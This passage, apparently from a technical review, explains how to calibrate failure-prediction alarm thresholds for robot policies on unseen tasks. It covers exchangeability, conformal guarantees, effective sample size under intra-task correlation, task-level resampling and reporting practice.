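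They also calibrate on whole sequences of steps, because each action changes what the robot faces next and so the steps aren't independent. Each sequence's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. Rollouts of the same task aren't independent either, which suggests calibrating on whole tasks.

Failure predictors use a related procedure. Developers record risk scores during successful rollouts, calculate the average curve and its usual spread, and measure how far each rollout rises above the average. They then set the alarm curve at the average plus a multiple of the spread, choosing a multiple large enough that most successful rollouts stay below the curve. If the average risk at some moment is 0.2, the spread is 0.1 and the multiple is 1.5, the alarm sounds at 0.35. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the robot will catch any particular share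 of failures.

### Why a new task breaks the guarantee

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the past cases and the new one would leave their joint probability unchanged. Another drink request from the same pool satisfies this, but a request to wipe up milk doesn't if all the past cases were fetching and sorting. Wiping might systematically score higher than all the past cases, and the robot would then raise a false alarm on every successful attempt.

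Tasks can still be exchangeable if the laboratory draws them at random from a larger list. Suppose it draws seven tasks, records one successful rollout of each, and sets the alarm threshold at the highest risk score reached in any of them. Then it draws an eighth task, which the robot also completes. Each of the eight rollouts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is at most 1/8. The probability of no false alarm is therefore at least 7/8, or 87.5%.

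With k tasks, this method can guarantee at most k/(k + 1), because no calibration score is higher than the maximum. A 95% guarantee requires 1/(k + 1) to be 0.05 or less, so k must be at least 19.

| Calibration tasks | Highest guarantee for a new task |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 7 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

Recording fifty rollouts of each task doesn't raise these limits unless the laboratory makes further assumptions. If an estimator gives every rollout of a task the same score, the 49 rollouts after the first add no information.

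The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because the false-alarm rate is an average across tasks. A rate of 12.5% could mean a 12.5% rate on every new task, or constant false alarms on one task in eight and none on the rest. The rate is again also an average over possible calibration sets. The laboratory would need 90 tasks to have 99% confidence that the particular tasks drawn give a false-alarm rate of 5% or less.

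The calculation gives no guarantee for a family of tasks that the laboratory deliberately kept out of the draw. For example, if the list contained no wiping tasks, even 90 tasks give no guarantee for wiping.

### Thresholds from seen tasks or from unseen ones

*SAFE* set alarm thresholds on seen tasks and applied them to unseen ones, as a robot would have to when first asked to wipe. On LIBERO, the thresholds came from 140 rollouts on seven seen tasks, including both successes and failures. If the policy succeeds 60% of the time, about 84 of those rollouts are successes, enough to support a guarantee above 98% for further attempts at the same mix of tasks. For a new task, even if it is drawn at random, seven tasks support a guarantee of at most 87.5%.

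False-alarm rates on unseen tasks were close to the target in two of the five settings and too high in the other three. None of the comparison methods consistently met the target either. These results come from a single split, so they don't show how often a threshold fails. *SAFE* acknowledges that calibration and test scores may not come from the same distribution. It also chose the network's settings on the same seen-task rollouts it used for the thresholds, which could make the thresholds slightly too low.

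A threshold may still work when the calibration data don't guarantee it. One setting that came close to the target had only three seen tasks for each robot. *FailureSpot* (2026) also sets its thresholds on three seen tasks, and tests them on 350 rollouts of seven others. Calibrating on three tasks can guarantee at most 75%, however many rollouts the test includes.

Liu and colleagues instead set ReAP's thresholds using other rollouts of the unseen tasks, so the calibration and test cases were much more alike. A direct comparison with their result would be unfair to a method whose thresholds were set on seen tasks.

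The false-alarm rate can miss its target even when calibration and test use the same tasks. Either of ReAP's two scores can trigger an alarm, so a rate of up to 15% for each can produce a rate of up to 30% overall. In one run of the main test, which used the same ten tasks for calibration and testing, ReAP raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA rollouts (28%) and 3 of 90 successful π0 rollouts (3%). Liu and colleagues state that their thresholds don't guarantee a false-alarm rate for a finite sample and that they measure the rate instead.

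The best measured results on new tasks come from Podolinsky and colleagues. Their method tests many candidate thresholds on the calibration data and certifies only those with strong evidence of meeting the targets for both false alarms and timely detection. On known tasks, the certified thresholds always met both targets, while the other methods did so in 57% to 71% of runs. On new tasks, the false-alarm target still failed in 14% to 60% of certified runs, so an owner couldn't treat the certificate as a guarantee.

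### Can a laboratory repair the threshold?

The most direct remedy is to record a few attempts at the new task. Nineteen successful attempts at wiping support a 95% guarantee for further attempts under the same conditions, and nine support 90%. If the robot succeeds at wiping 30% of the time, it needs about 63 attempts to get nineteen successes, and a person has to clean up after the 44 or so failures. For their real-robot tests, Liu and colleagues set aside 20 to 50 successful rollouts per task. Collecting that many is reasonable for a task the robot will do every day, such as folding cloth, but not for one that its owner requests only once.

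Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to past cases that are more common in the new setting. If a new owner asks for drawer tasks four times as often, each drawer rollout can count four times. This corrects for a different mix of known tasks, but it can't help with wiping if the calibration data contain no wiping rollouts to reweight.

Hierarchical methods treat tasks as the main unit and rollouts as samples within each task. Their guarantees apply to new tasks from the same pool, but the methods need at least as many tasks as the table above shows.

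Online methods adjust the threshold as the robot works. To aim for false alarms in 10% of successful attempts, a robot could raise its threshold by 0.09 after every false alarm and lower it by 0.01 after every success without one. The changes cancel out when one successful attempt in ten has a false alarm. The method doesn't require exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run average, so it guarantees nothing about the first attempt at wiping. It also requires knowing whether the robot would have succeeded after each alarm, which nobody finds out if a person takes over.

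*SAFECAST* (2026) studies another approach, which is to alter known situations and use the altered versions in both training and calibration. This could make thresholds more reliable when the light or the objects change. It is less promising for new skills, because altered versions of a task such as fetching a Coke are still fetching tasks.

If anyone can ask a robot for anything, the easiest safeguard is probably the distance rule, where the robot asks for help whenever a request is too different from the tested tasks.

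### How 500 rollouts can count as 32

Rollouts of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. The intra-task correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. It is 0 if the task makes no difference to the outcome, and 1 if all rollouts of a task end the same way.

Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate an average failure rate from k tasks with m rollouts each. Each outcome has variance σ², and two outcomes from the same task have covariance ρσ². The sum over one task contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

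mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Adding the k independent tasks multiplies this by k, and dividing the total by km to get the average divides the variance by (km)². The result is

variance of the average = (σ²/km) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For km independent rollouts, the variance would be σ²/km. The correlation therefore reduces the effective number of rollouts to

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 10 tasks, 50 rollouts each and ρ = 0.3, the effective number of rollouts is 500/15.7, or about 32. If the measured failure rate is 50%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Treating the 500 rollouts as independent would give a margin of about 4 points. Even a million rollouts of each task would raise the effective number only to 10/0.3, or about 33.

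A correlation of 0.3 is plausible for robots. The success rates that *SAFE* lists for its SimplerEnv tasks imply about 0.15 for one robot and 0.2 for the other, though four tasks per robot give only a rough estimate. Including tasks that the robot almost always completes, such as the Coke task left out of that test, would usually increase the correlation. The correlation for false alarms is separate and could be much higher if an estimator flags every attempt at some tasks and none at others.

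Within-task AUROC is a little different, because its value is very noisy for a task with few rollouts. The table compares ways to divide 500 rollouts among tasks, assuming that half of all attempts fail, ρ is 0.3, and the true within-task AUROC has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks.

| Tasks × rollouts | Effective rollouts for the failure rate | Standard error of the failure rate | Standard error of within-task AUROC |
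|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 50 | 32 | 8.9 points | 0.039 |
| 25 × 20 | 75 | 5.8 points | 0.031 |
| 50 × 10 | 135 | 4.3 points | 0.028 |
| 100 × 5 | 227 | 3.3 points | 0.028 |

Ten to twenty rollouts per task looks like a good compromise. Using only five would leave many tasks with no failures or no successes, without making the AUROC more precise.

The number of tasks depends on the precision needed. If within-task AUROCs vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 12 tasks give a 95% interval of ±0.10 around the average, and just under 40 give ±0.05. Each distance band needs its own tasks. For example, four wiping tasks with an average AUROC of 0.70 and the same standard deviation would have a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.94, which includes 0.5, the AUROC of guessing.

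Even 40 wiping tasks would support a claim only about wiping. For a claim about new skills in general, the sample size is the number of task families, which is two if the held-out tasks are all wiping or pouring.

Using more tasks doesn't have to take more robot time. The real-arm test of *SAFE* used 780 rollouts on 13 tasks. The same number of rollouts could have covered 78 tasks with ten rollouts each, enough for 19 calibration tasks and more than 50 for training and testing. The extra work would be finding objects, arranging scenes and defining success for 65 more tasks.

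### Resampling tasks and repeating splits

A laboratory can calculate a 95% interval for the AUROC or false-alarm rate without assuming a value for ρ. From ten held-out tasks, it draws ten at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the metric on all the rollouts from the drawn tasks, then repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two estimators, it calculates the difference between their results on the same drawn tasks each time, which removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty.

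Drawing individual rollouts instead of whole tasks would treat 500 rollouts as 500 independent pieces of evidence and make the interval far too narrow. Drawing tasks is also unreliable when there are very few. Four tasks allow only 35 different combinations, so with so few, the laboratory should show each task's result and not rely on an interval.

Averaging over many random splits also makes the result depend less on which tasks happen to be withheld. With ten tasks, there are 120 ways to withhold three, and a single random split may withhold easy ones. But even after a hundred splits, the evidence comes from only ten tasks, so dividing the standard deviation across splits by the square root of the number of splits would make the result look too certain.

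Repeating only the training shows even less about a method's accuracy on other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested every method on the same three unseen tasks and reported the variation between training runs. FIPER's standard deviation was 0.000, but its accuracy on three other tasks could still be very different.

### What to report

A report on an estimator's performance on new tasks should include:

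- the claim, and whether the tasks were new to the estimator, the policy or both;
- the number of families, tasks and rollouts in each distance band, with the successes and failures for each task;
- pooled and within-task AUROC for each band, and how many tasks had no within-task AUROC;
- the same results for task identity, a nearest-neighbour score, stated confidence and a score that needs no failure data;
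- the gap between average risk and failure rate on each task;
- false alarms per successful episode, and the share of failures caught early enough to act;
- which tasks and rollouts set the threshold, the error rate it was meant to achieve and the rate measured on new tasks;
- intervals from resampling whole tasks, or whole families if the claim is about new skills;
- the result for every held-out task, including those where the estimator did badly.
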